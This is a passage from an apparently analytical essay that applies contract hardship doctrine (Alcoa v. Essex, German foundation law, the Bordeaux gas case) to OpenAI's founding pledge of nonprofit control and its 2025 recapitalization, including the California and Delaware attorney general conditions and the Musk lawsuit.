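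Zundel (1982), in *Equitable Reformation of Long-Term Contracts*, took up the judge's phrase, a "new spirit" of contract law, and presented the decision as a break with the courts' traditional reluctance to alter obligations. The new spirit did not spread, and two decades later White and Peters (2002), in *A Footnote for Jack Dawson*, called the case "notorious". It was the subject of the last articles by John Dawson, an American scholar who had written about the German inflation cases since the 1930s and thought the German judges had done all they could. In a 1935 study of American inflation, Dawson had wanted judges to stay out unless purely monetary causes had moved prices, independently of ordinary supply and demand. Alcoa would have had trouble passing that test, because although Judge Teitelbaum described its difficulty as a problem of inflation, he also found that energy-intensive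 services had risen much faster than prices in general, which is more a change in one market than in the value of money.

Under the formulations that *Revolting Developments* (Wirtz, 2012) quotes as the leading American ones, an unexpected event still discharges the duty instead of revising it. *Alcoa v. Essex* is therefore a poor guide to what an American judge would do today, but it is much more useful for showing how one might calculate the adjustment in a legal system that allows adaptation.

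### The tools of adaptation

All three cases were about a price. A judge can also change the quantity, timing or duration, suspend a term, or substitute a different performance. These other changes matter more for a promise that has no price to adjust, such as OpenAI's pledge that a nonprofit would control it.

A court can often restore the original balance by changing either the quantity or the price. In a Michigan case of 1951 that the Pennsylvania court relied on, a contractor agreed to clear trees and brush from a tract of land for $59,000. Both sides believed the tract covered 239 acres, but it covered 545. A judge who heard the case before the work began could have cut the job back to 239 acres. The contractor had done the work by the time of the lawsuit, so the judges awarded it the value of the extra clearing. The German land exchange of 2011 offered a similar choice, because the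 landowner could have made up the town's shortfall of 10,067 square metres in land or in money.

A change of date can make a change of price unnecessary. SKW Schwarz describes a couple who had hired a hall for a 70-person wedding party on 1 May 2020, which pandemic rules then prohibited. The owner offered them many other dates, including some in 2021, but they declined and wanted their money back. In March 2022 the Bundesgerichtshof held that they still owed the full rent. They had been married since 2018 and gave no reason why the party had to be on that day. A new date would have given both sides almost everything they had bargained for. A couple with a dying parent, or with guests who could travel only once, would have had a much stronger argument for a refund.

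Extending a contract can make up for lost time. In May 2022 the Bundesgerichtshof ordered a gym to repay fees it had collected while it had to stay closed. The gym had tried to keep them by adding the missing months to the end of the membership. One reason for the ruling was that a special statutory rule for such cases took priority over section 313, so the decision does not rule out extensions in general. But extra months are worth little to a member who has moved away or given up exercise, so a judge would need to check that the performance is as useful later as it would have been at the time.

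Suspension suits a temporary obstacle. In March 1918 the First Division of the Reichsgericht refused a claimant who had asked for either a higher price or a suspension of its duties until peace came. When the Third Division decided the steam case two years later, it explained this refusal as a response to the contract and conditions of 1918, not as a general rule. A suspended term may never return unless the judge names the event that will revive it or a date for reviewing the suspension. The Alcoa formula avoided this problem because the original indexed price returned automatically once it was enough to give Alcoa its one cent.

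The boldest tool is to substitute a different performance for the promised one. In *Parev Products v. Rokeach* (1941), which Judge Teitelbaum also discussed, a company that paid royalties on one food product began to sell a competing product called Kea. A federal appeal court thought it too harsh to ban Kea, since the company would have lost the business to outsiders, but it also thought it unfair to leave the owner of the first product with nothing. The judges read a new term into the contract that let the company sell Kea but required it to make up any royalties lost through the competition.

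In choosing among these tools, what each side wanted from the promise is a better guide than the number of words altered. Moving the wedding party to a new date would have changed one of the most important terms in the contract, but it was still closer to the original than a refund, because the couple would have had their party and the owner the rent. It also helps to leave alone any term that the change in circumstances did not affect. Judge Teitelbaum left the amount of aluminium and the length of the contract as they were, since nothing had gone wrong with either.

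By the same measure, substitution calls for the most caution. It worked for Parev because Parev had wanted royalties from the contract, and money could replace them exactly. A promisee who wanted the conduct itself gets something quite different when the judge accepts a payment instead. For such a promise, a narrower version of the same duty will usually be closer to the original than a generous payment.

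## Applying contract rules to a pledge made to the public

The Berlin steam case and *Alcoa v. Essex* each involved a written contract, two parties and a price that the judges could adjust. A founding pledge, in which an organisation announces whom it will serve and how, often has none of these. Hardship law can still help to adapt such a pledge, but several of its rules need a substitute for the missing contract, price or second party.

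### What a public pledge lacks

A contract needs someone to accept it, but nobody accepts a founding pledge in that way. The founders publish it, donors and employees may act on it, and most of the people who stand to benefit never hear of it. The pledge may not bind the organisation unless it appears in a document with legal force, such as a charter or a gift agreement. An organisation that is free to change its pledge doesn't need a hardship doctrine, so the analogy to contract is useful only if the pledge is binding or the organisation wants to treat it as binding.

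Without a price, it is harder for a judge to find hardship and to relieve it. The public pays nothing for most pledges, so there is no exchange to become unbalanced, although keeping the pledge may become far more expensive. The judge also cannot divide the extra cost by raising a price. The judge would have to change what the organisation does, and few such changes can be split evenly.

The beneficiaries may also disagree about how to adapt the promise. If an AI company promises to publish its research for everyone's benefit, a scientist who wants to study its models and a bank that worries about hackers would want very different adaptations.

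Negotiation is the most serious problem, because the public has appointed nobody to answer a request for new terms. Unlike the landowner in the German land exchange, the public has no duty to co-operate, so a judge cannot treat its silence as consent. A commercial buyer has a strong reason to check a supplier's figures before agreeing to pay more. With a public pledge, the same directors can declare the hardship, draft the new terms and approve them, and some may profit from the change. Public officials can provide some of the missing scrutiny, as the attorneys general of California and Delaware did when OpenAI restructured.

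### Model rules for one-sided promises

The lack of a contract is the easiest gap to fill. The *Draft Common Frame of Reference (DCFR)* (von Bar, Clive and Schulte-Nölke, eds., 2009), a set of model rules, makes a promise binding without anyone's acceptance if the person making it intends it to be legally binding. Article III.–1:110 gives such promises the same hardship relief as contracts, since it also covers obligations from a "unilateral juridical act", a statement that one person makes intending it to have legal effect.

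A court may vary or end such an obligation only if an exceptional change has made it so onerous that it would be "manifestly unjust" to hold the debtor (the person who owes the performance) to it. Four conditions apply:

- The change came after the debtor took on the obligation.
- The debtor did not take the possibility or scale of the change into account, and could not reasonably have done so.
- The debtor did not assume the risk of the change, and nobody could reasonably regard it as having done so.
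- The debtor tried, reasonably and in good faith, to negotiate a fair adjustment.

This test suits a pledge better than the one in the UNIDROIT Principles, because a judge can apply it to a debtor who receives nothing in return. The word "scale" also helps an organisation that expected its costs to grow, but not a hundredfold. The article does not separately require the change to be beyond the debtor's control, but a judge would be unlikely to find it manifestly unjust to leave a debtor with a burden it created itself.

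The article is less helpful on the remedy. A court may vary the obligation to make it "reasonable and equitable in the new circumstances", but the article doesn't mention restoring an earlier balance. A one-sided promise has no such balance, so only the promise's purpose can keep the judge's version close to the original. The negotiation condition is also awkward, because the drafters made no exception for a promise to the public at large. An organisation could perhaps satisfy it by publishing its accounts and proposed terms, inviting objections, and talking to whichever official protects the public's interest.

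Many pledges would fail before a judge considered hardship, because the organisation never intended to bind itself. Founders who file a charter presumably intend it to have legal effect, but those who write a blog post about their ideals often do not. The DCFR offers little to people who relied on the blog post. Under its rules, a party acts in bad faith if it contradicts its earlier statements after another party has reasonably relied on them, but bad faith does not in itself entitle the other party to performance or damages. At most, it may prevent the first party from using a right or defence. Because the DCFR is a scholars' draft and not law, it shows that hardship relief can work without a contract, but not that any court would grant it to an American nonprofit.

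Romanian judges can also revise the conditions attached to a gift. According to *Revision of the conditions and charges which affect gratuitous acts*, a recipient may ask a court to do this when events the donor did not foresee make it impossible to carry out the conditions as prescribed. The judge follows the spirit of the donor's wishes, though not necessarily the letter. A nonprofit is in a similar position when it has accepted money for a stated purpose and can no longer pursue that purpose as planned.

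### Changing the purpose of a German foundation

German foundation law is a better guide to the remedy, and it also makes the state responsible for protecting the promise. A German foundation has assets and a purpose but no members or owners. The state supervises it for that reason, according to *Informationen zur Stiftungsgründung und Stiftungsarbeit* (2024), a guide from the regional authority Bezirksregierung Detmold. Officials check that the foundation follows its founder's will, pursues its purpose and preserves its assets.

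The rules used to be spread across the BGB and the differing laws of the German states. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Vereinheitlichung des Stiftungsrechts* (2021), the federal government's bill for uniform rules, was a response to the disputes this caused. The new rules took effect on 1 July 2023. Under section 85 of the BGB, the conditions become stricter the more an amendment affects the foundation's character. Bezirksregierung Detmold's *Stiftungsrechtsreform* (2022) distinguishes three levels:

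- A foundation may replace its purpose, or restrict it substantially, only if it can no longer fulfil that purpose permanently and sustainably, or if the purpose endangers the common good.
- It may change its purpose in a lesser way, or alter another provision that shapes its character, only if circumstances have changed substantially since its founding and the amendment is necessary to adapt to them.
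- It may make any other amendment that helps it to fulfil its purpose.

The middle level is closest to a hardship rule. It usually covers the foundation's name, its seat, the way it pursues its purpose and the management of its core assets, according to *Legal Update Stiftungsrechtsreform* (2023), a briefing by the law firm GÖRG. Changes such as currency devaluation, new legislation and the loss of assets may justify an amendment.

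At every level, the amendment must fit the founder's declared or presumed will. The town of Gerlingen explains in its guidance on the procedure that a foundation may bring that will up to date but may not change its general direction. What counts is the founder's will at the time of founding, so founders cannot rewrite the purpose just because they later change their minds. An official has to work out what the founder would have wanted, much as a judge applying section 313 has to work out what two parties would have agreed.

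The supervising authority must approve any amendment, so the directors cannot change a foundation's statutes alone. According to a paper from the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, the city-state's parliament, the authority can also amend the statutes itself or end the foundation, so the directors cannot block a necessary change forever. Section 87, like section 313, puts adaptation before termination. The directors should dissolve a foundation that can no longer fulfil its purpose, unless an amendment would enable it to do so again.

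If these rules applied to OpenAI, its purpose of making AI benefit humanity would be the hardest thing to change. Nonprofit control, capped returns and openness look more like methods of pursuing that purpose, and a foundation may alter its methods only as far as new circumstances require. This classification is debatable, because founders can make a particular method part of the purpose.

The middle level is also more lenient than ordinary hardship law, since the change in circumstances need not have been unforeseeable or beyond the foundation's control. Swiss law may be more lenient still. According to a commentary on Omnilex, a legal research service, the Swiss rule on reorganising a foundation is a form of *rebus sic stantibus*, and it is enough that there are compelling reasons and the change would serve the purpose substantially better. Leniency does little harm when nobody owns the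 foundation or profits from the amendment, but it is riskier when the organisation controls a company whose investors and managers stand to gain. US charity law has its own doctrines for changing a trust, cy-près and deviation.

### The Bordeaux gas case

A foundation can usually wait while officials consider an amendment, but a gasworks has to keep running. In 1904 Bordeaux granted a private company a concession to supply the city with gas, under a contract that capped the price. During the First World War, the enemy occupied most of the coal-producing regions of continental Europe, and shipping became scarce. The price of coal, from which the company made its gas, rose further than either party could have expected. The company asked for a higher price and for compensation from the city, but the local administrative tribunal rejected its claims in July 1915.

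On appeal, the Conseil d'Etat (1916), France's highest administrative court, agreed with the city that a concession holder bears ordinary changes in the price of its materials. But it found that this increase had completely upset the contract and that applying the old terms unchanged would be excessive. It also rejected the company's argument that it should not have to pay anything towards coal above 28 francs a tonne, the price that the company said corresponded to the maximum price of gas. In the earlier formula, the company's proposal would have made R the increase up to 28 francs and S equal to one, so the city would have paid for all of the increase above that price.

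The judges held that the company had to keep supplying gas with all its means of production, because the public interest required it. In return, the company had to bear only the share of the extra cost that a reasonable interpretation of the contract left with it, and the city had to compensate it for the rest. This arrangement would last only as long as the abnormal situation. The judges told the company and the city to try to agree on the amount of compensation, and left the decision to the local tribunal if the two could not agree.

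Fernandez's *Compagnie générale d'éclairage à la Régie municipale, Bordeaux (1916-1919)* traces the change from the private company to a city-run utility. The company's claims for compensation were back in court seven years after the first ruling, in the Conseil d'Etat's *Compagnie générale d'éclairage de Bordeaux c. Ville de Bordeaux* (1923). But the judges had separated the question of who should pay from whether the service should continue, so the dispute did not entitle the company to stop the service. The doctrine is still in use, and Pez-Lavergne's *Modification des contrats de la commande publique et théorie de l'imprévision* discusses an opinion the Conseil d'État gave on it in September 2022.

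The decision is a good model for a public pledge in its concern for continuity and its time limit, but not in its payment to the company. Bordeaux had a city government that could bargain for the residents and pay the company from public funds. When a nonprofit's costs soar, the extra money is more likely to come from investors, who want something in return, and whatever they receive may come out of what the organisation promised the public. The public in Bordeaux paid the company to keep its promise, whereas an organisation that wants to be released from part of its promise should expect to compensate the public.

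### Musk v. OpenAI

The lawsuit that came closest to testing OpenAI's founding pledges was Elon Musk's, and it was not about hardship. Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, gave it $38 million over several years and left its board in 2018. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman in federal court in California. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), the claims that went to the jury were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Musk also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach with its investments.

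Musk wanted the defendants to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit, Altman and Brockman to lose their posts, and the court to dismantle the for-profit business. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had donated without conditions and that he therefore had no charitable trust to enforce, as Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports. OpenAI also denied promising to stay a nonprofit forever, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

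One of OpenAI's arguments resembled a plea of hardship. Its lawyers said the company had to restructure to compete in an expensive race against Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). But they were defending a change OpenAI had already made, not asking for adapted terms.

On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, a nine-member advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jurors deliberated for less than two hours and stopped at the first question on the verdict form. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted their finding and dismissed the claims. Neither she nor the jury decided whether a charitable trust existed or whether anyone had breached it.

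Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that the judge suggested the appeal would be difficult because timing was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's finding. Even if Musk won on timing, a court would probably still have to decide the merits.

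The argument over timing shows how hard it is to enforce a pledge that an organisation changes in stages. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit arm dated from 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or that he was not aware of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023, a deal that by his account removed the caps on profit. Anyone trying to enforce such a pledge has to guess which step will count as the breach. In hardship law, the party that wants to change the promise has to act first. This is much better for the public, because an organisation knows its plans before anyone else does.

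None of the main remedies Musk sought would have adapted the pledge. He wanted to undo the restructuring and recover the gains from it, while OpenAI denied that it owed him anything. If the jury had reached the merits, it would not have had to consider whether some smaller change could have met OpenAI's need for money.

### Five questions for the worked examples

Five questions can take the place of the price and the bargaining partner that a public pledge lacks:

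1. What did the organisation promise, and for what purpose?
2. Which term does the change in circumstances burden?
3. What is the smallest change that removes the burden?
4. What does the public receive in return?
5. Does the relief end when the burden does?

Suppose a foundation runs a swimming pool and promises free entry to everyone, so that all the children in the town can learn to swim. Its income is €600,000 a year, and it spends €100,000 on heating and €400,000 on everything else. Then the price of heating triples, and the foundation is €100,000 short.

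The pledge's purpose is to teach the town's children to swim, and the burdened term is free entry for everyone. Charging adults who live outside the town is probably the smallest sufficient change, if it can raise €100,000. Charging the children would also close the gap, but it would damage the purpose, and selling the pool to a gym chain would abandon that purpose. The price of heating does not justify cutting the swimming lessons, so it helps to identify the burdened term before choosing a remedy.

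What the foundation gives the public in return should depend on how much it gains. If the new fee brings in exactly €100,000, it only covers the shortfall, and the foundation may owe the public little more than published accounts. If the fee brings in €150,000, the extra €50,000 should pay for something the public values, such as more lessons. Once heating costs fall to €200,000, the original income covers all the costs again and the fee should end. A permanent burden can justify permanent relief, but the foundation should have to show that the burden has lasted.

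The worked examples assume for the sake of argument that OpenAI faced hardship. That is disputed because OpenAI could foresee the cost of competing when it made its later pledges. Michigan Public reports that OpenAI's founders were already convinced by 2017 that they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers. OpenAI also had some control over the cost, since it chose to compete in building the most advanced systems and might have pursued its purpose more cheaply.

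## Worked example: nonprofit control of OpenAI

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation. Its stated goal was to advance digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (OpenAI, 2024) recalls that OpenAI expected progress to come mainly from researchers' ideas and thought supercomputers less important, so a nonprofit funded by donations seemed suitable. The nonprofit raised $137 million in cash.

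In 2019 the board created a for-profit company under the nonprofit so that OpenAI could raise money from investors. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, sets out the terms. The nonprofit's board controlled the new company, which adopted the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Investors accepted a cap on their returns, and OpenAI warned them that its duty to the mission took "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". OpenAI might never make a profit, and it could spend all its cash on research without owing investors anything.

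OpenAI's Charter, its published statement of principles, includes the line "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes it alongside similar statements from OpenAI's rivals Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Charter also contains a more specific commitment. If a safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it.

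OpenAI had also reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI. The board could therefore have decided never to sell it, as Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out. Not For Private Gain is a campaign by a former OpenAI employee and members of two advocacy groups.

OpenAI had promised that a board with a duty to the mission would direct the whole business. This was meant to keep the pursuit of profit from determining how OpenAI built and used AGI. OpenAI's letter quotes former employees who called this structure a "fundamental safeguard ensuring OpenAI would never stray" from its mission.

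The original form of nonprofit control was weaker in practice than on paper, though this does not reduce what OpenAI had promised. In November 2023, the only time the board used that control against the company's leadership, it removed Sam Altman as chief executive and then reinstated him after nearly every employee backed him.

### Which term the need for capital burdened

In 2019 OpenAI estimated that it would have to raise about $10 billion to build AGI. GPT-3, the language model it released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 had two years earlier. In a letter published in *Evolving OpenAI's structure* (OpenAI, 2025), Altman put the amount needed at hundreds of billions of dollars, and perhaps eventually trillions.

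The $10 billion was for building AGI, while Altman's figure was for making OpenAI's services available to everyone, so the increase reflects a larger ambition as well as the price of computing. A judge who allowed for that would probably still accept that OpenAI needed far more money than it had planned for.

Nonprofit control was less obviously an obstacle. In its letter to California, OpenAI said that many potential investors had stayed out of its recent funding rounds because it lacked "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests". In December 2024 it had likewise written that investors needed "conventional equity". Neither statement mentions who appoints the directors. *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, an analysis in the critical newsletter Obsolete, reports that OpenAI said in the letter that nonprofit governance had put investors off, but OpenAI's complaint there was about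 the unusual form of the investment.

One passage in the December 2024 announcement does concern control: OpenAI complained that its structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". This is an objection to putting the mission first, which was central to the promise. The duty may have been a real obstacle for some investors. But a supplier that finds its fixed price inconvenient has not shown that the price caused its trouble, and OpenAI gave no names or amounts to show how many investors had objected to the board's duty rather than to their own unusual financial rights.

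OpenAI also faced a restriction unrelated to the nonprofit. Fortune reports that its 2019 partnership with Microsoft limited its ability to raise capital until a new agreement between the two companies lifted the limit in October 2025.

Luigi Zingales, a University of Chicago finance professor quoted in Obsolete, doubted that there was any burden. He argued that a cap of 100 times the money invested hardly constrained fundraising, so the only reason to move control was to escape the duty to benefit humanity. The evidence doesn't establish that motive, because investors can dislike a complicated security even if its cap will probably never affect them, and OpenAI may have wanted simpler shares for that reason alone. But that reason supports changing the shares while leaving control where it was.

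OpenAI also told California that the investments it had secured were conditional on near-term changes to its structure. A judge would give this little weight, because a party that promises a new investor to change an old commitment has created that pressure, like the manufacturer that closes its own cheaper plant. The conditions explain why OpenAI was in a hurry, but they do not show that the commitment had become unworkable.

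### Three ways to raise the money

OpenAI's December 2024 plan was to turn the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares. A PBC is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose, and Delaware law requires its directors to balance that purpose against the interests of shareholders and others the company affects. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would own shares in it and hire staff for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science.

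This would have ended the promise of control and replaced it with money. Money could replace the royalties in *Parev*, but OpenAI's promise was about who would decide how to build AGI, which a grant to a hospital doesn't affect. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, worried that a well-funded nonprofit would give the PBC too much leeway to become a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024).

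OpenAI abandoned that part of the plan in May 2025, saying it had listened to civic leaders and held discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The for-profit arm would still become a PBC with ordinary shares, but the nonprofit would control it. OpenAI completed this recapitalization on 28 October 2025, exchanging the old investment terms for ordinary shares. The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the for-profit company is OpenAI Group PBC.

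OpenAI announced the terms it wanted, negotiated, and left the nonprofit in control in the meantime, which resembles the procedure in Article 6.2.3 of the UNIDROIT Principles. But there were also two signs that its request was tactical. Its first proposal changed a term that the need for capital had barely affected, and, according to Obsolete, its case relied on tight deadlines attached to investments of tens of billions of dollars.

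OpenAI could have made a smaller change by selling ordinary shares that gave investors no say over directors, and keeping the mission ahead of profit in every decision. Ordinary shares combine a claim on profits with votes, but a company can sell the claim with little voting power attached. This change would have removed the feature that investors had complained about most and left the rest of the promise in force.

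The best evidence that investors would have bought such shares is that they accepted similar terms in October 2025. They took shares in a company whose directors only the nonprofit can appoint, and whose board must ignore shareholders' interests on questions of safety. Special voting rights are also common in companies that want to protect their founders' power. According to Not For Private Gain, the *Financial Times* reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering such rights for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off a takeover bid by Elon Musk.

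It is harder to know whether investors would have accepted the mission coming first in everything. Those who invested from 2019 onwards had accepted this, but they were putting in far less money. If new investors had refused, OpenAI could have let directors weigh shareholders' interests on a list of commercial matters and kept the mission first everywhere else. Instead, the structure it adopted has directors balance the mission against other interests by default, with exceptions only for safety and security.

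OpenAI's argument is strongest on the nonprofit's control of AGI. Investors who are asked for tens of billions of dollars have good reason to worry that the nonprofit might withhold the most valuable product. *Not For Private Gain* regretted losing this term but conceded that it might be difficult to reconcile with a stock market listing. Some adaptation was probably necessary, such as limiting the nonprofit's right to withhold AGI to cases where selling it would endanger the public.

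| | Structure from 2019 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 structure | Least change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors' stake | Capped share of profits | Ordinary shares | Ordinary shares | Ordinary shares with no say over directors |
| Control of the business | The nonprofit's board | The PBC, with the nonprofit as a minority shareholder | PBC directors whom the nonprofit appoints | PBC directors whom only the nonprofit appoints and removes |
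| Place of the mission | Ahead of profit | Balanced against other interests | Alone on safety and security, balanced on other matters | Ahead of profit, except perhaps on listed commercial matters |
| Government of AGI | The nonprofit | The PBC | The PBC, subject to the nonprofit's powers over safety | The nonprofit, with a narrower right to withhold it |

### The California memorandum

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed with the nonprofit and dated 27 October, fixed the new structure. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed not to object to the recapitalization, relying on OpenAI's description of how the new structure would work. Either side can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither can end the agreement without the other's written consent.

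The nonprofit's control depends on its Class N shares. As long as the nonprofit holds them, its board has the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors. The board can also remove directors, but the memorandum does not describe that power as exclusive. Not For Private Gain found the reason in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, which also lets shareholders remove a director by a two-thirds vote. The other shareholders may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

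That vote would be hard to win at present. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26 per cent of the company when the recapitalization closed, Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47. If each share carries one vote, holders of about nine-tenths of the shares outside the Foundation would have to vote for removal to reach two-thirds of the total. Even then, the nonprofit would choose the replacement. But directors who know that shareholders can remove them have a reason to keep those shareholders content. OpenAI has not explained why its need for capital required giving shareholders this power.

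The Class N shares also carry vetoes. The PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to:

- change its governance guidelines
- change the public benefit named in its certificate
- merge, sell itself or sell material assets
- issue more Class N shares
- create other shares that vote on the election of directors, with an exception for certain Class B shares
- amend its certificate or bylaws in a way that singles out the Class N shares for harm

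These protect the nonprofit's formal position well. Without the veto over new voting shares, for example, the PBC could have left the Class N shares unchanged but made them irrelevant by issuing other voting shares.

On safety and security matters, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee has "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on these matters. It can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair must sit on the nonprofit's board and not on the PBC's, but may attend all the PBC's board meetings and see what its directors see. The first chair under the agreement was Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University.

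Much depends on what counts as safety and security, which the memorandum does not define. Lobbying against a safety law, for example, might or might not qualify. A contract between the PBC and the nonprofit details the approval right. OpenAI has to give that contract to the attorney general but does not have to make it public.

The memorandum also requires the PBC to publish the Charter as the principles it will follow in carrying out the mission. This preserves the commitment to stop competing with a safer project and start helping it. Not For Private Gain welcomed that, but noted that the commitment would have to appear in the PBC's certificate of incorporation to be legally binding.

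The nonprofit must give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to certain changes, including a change in who controls the PBC, a new mission, a material reduction in the rights of the Class N shares, and a move out of California. Three weeks is short, considering that Delaware's review of the recapitalization took more than a year. It helps that the 21 days do not start until the notice contains all the material facts, and that the attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. But the notice only gives the attorney general time to act. To stop a change, the office would have to persuade OpenAI or go to court.

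The most important weakness is that the nonprofit's directors may give up the Class N shares, and with them the vetoes and the right to appoint directors. "The decision whether to relinquish" the shares, "if ever, is in the control of the NFP Board" (the nonprofit's board). The directors' duty to the mission limits this, since surrendering control for nothing would be difficult to justify. Surrender would also presumably count as a change of control and trigger the 21 days' notice, although the memorandum does not say so expressly. Even so, a promise of control that the promisor can end by its own decision is much weaker than the one OpenAI made in 2019. Investors' need for ordinary shares does not explain the clause, because they could hold ordinary shares even if the nonprofit were not free to give up its Class N shares.

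### Delaware's conditions

The Delaware Attorney General's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out a nearly identical list. Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024 and hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company. Her office says that it and the California attorney general's office prompted OpenAI to drop its plan to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business.

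Delaware law also provides someone to negotiate with, which a public pledge usually lacks. The attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity, although only Delaware's voters elect her. Because Jennings could block the transaction in court, OpenAI had to negotiate with someone who did not stand to profit from it.

The two states worded one condition differently. Delaware required that within a year the nonprofit have at least two directors who did not sit on the PBC's board, including the safety committee's chair. California required that "at least one current NFP director", besides the chair, serve only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI could meet Delaware's condition by adding a new director, but California's might require someone already on both boards to leave the PBC's, which would separate the boards more.

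### What the public received in return

Critics valued the safety committee more than any other concession, but it was not new. OpenAI (2024) announced it in May 2024, in *OpenAI board forms safety and security committee*, as a group that would make recommendations to the full board. The board gave it wider authority that September, and California's memorandum preserves those powers "consistent with current practice". The nonprofit also already controlled the company and owed its duty to the mission. The public therefore gained a great deal compared with the December 2024 plan, but mostly by keeping part of what it already had under the promise.

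Some parts of the arrangement were new. OpenAI's commitments became an agreement that a state can enforce. The PBC must report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Its senior staff must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and members of a nonprofit committee must be available twice a year. The PBC must also supply the nonprofit with staff, research and technology for free, and the nonprofit's board makes the final decision about how much it reasonably needs. Not For Private Gain suggested the attorneys general might end up supervising OpenAI more actively than before, even though they now had less to supervise. The Foundation's stake in the company is better considered with capped returns, because it mainly compensates for those.

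In exchange, the public lost the nonprofit's right to govern AGI and the mission's priority in matters other than safety and security. That is a poor trade if ordinary shares alone would have solved the problem, but it is easier to defend if investors would have refused to buy into a company that always put the mission first.

The relief also outlasts the burden, unlike the extra payment in the Bordeaux gas case and the price formula in *Alcoa v. Essex*. The memorandum does not restore the directors' wider duty if OpenAI becomes profitable enough to finance itself. The ordinary shares had to be permanent because they are hard to take back from people who have paid for them, but the change to the directors' duty could have had a review date. The memorandum expressly leaves only one later change to the nonprofit's board, the surrender of the Class N shares.

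### Whether control survived

OpenAI and the attorneys general of California and Delaware have defended the recapitalization. In *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, wrote that the nonprofit "remains in control" and that discussions with the two states had improved the plan. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's attorney general said the concessions ensured that OpenAI would use charitable assets for their intended purpose and would prioritize safety. Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, said OpenAI had committed to a structure that put safety and security first.

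Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, disagreed. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, he called the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. He compared the Foundation to a corporate foundation that serves its company. Not For Private Gain called the result "a significant downgrade" from the nonprofit's earlier control but a substantial improvement on the first plan.

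The overlap between the boards is the main reason for doubt. The nonprofit's directors can dismiss the PBC's directors, but in October 2025 all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the PBC's board. CalMatters asked OpenAI how it would preserve the Foundation's independence and got no answer (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025). OpenAI says shared directors help the mission and commercial success advance together and avoid "fragmented governance".

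In the old structure, a single board ran everything under a single duty, so overlap was not a problem. Now the same people owe a duty to the mission as directors of the nonprofit and a duty to balance the mission against shareholders' interests as directors of the PBC. The memorandum requires them to attend annual training on the difference. Training can help an honest director notice a conflict, but someone who has just approved a product launch for the PBC is badly placed to judge that decision for the nonprofit.

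The requirement that most PBC directors be independent is weaker than it seems, because the PBC's board decides who counts as independent. Obsolete cites research by two watchdog groups, which found that three of the directors OpenAI called independent ran businesses that were OpenAI customers or stood to gain from its commercial success.

Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, thought the overlap mattered less than it appeared to because the nonprofit's directors still owed their duty to the mission, and two state attorneys general could enforce that duty. This is the best argument that control survived, but it makes that control depend on the attorneys general being willing to sue.

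Weissman's "illusory" is too strong for safety decisions. Kolter testified at the *Musk v. Altman* trial that his committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He reported no resistance. Not For Private Gain (2026) found this encouraging, though OpenAI has not published when or why the committee intervened. Weissman's description is closer to the truth for pricing, partnerships, lobbying and the sale of AGI, because there the nonprofit can do little except replace directors, most of whom are also its own directors.

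### The first year under the new structure

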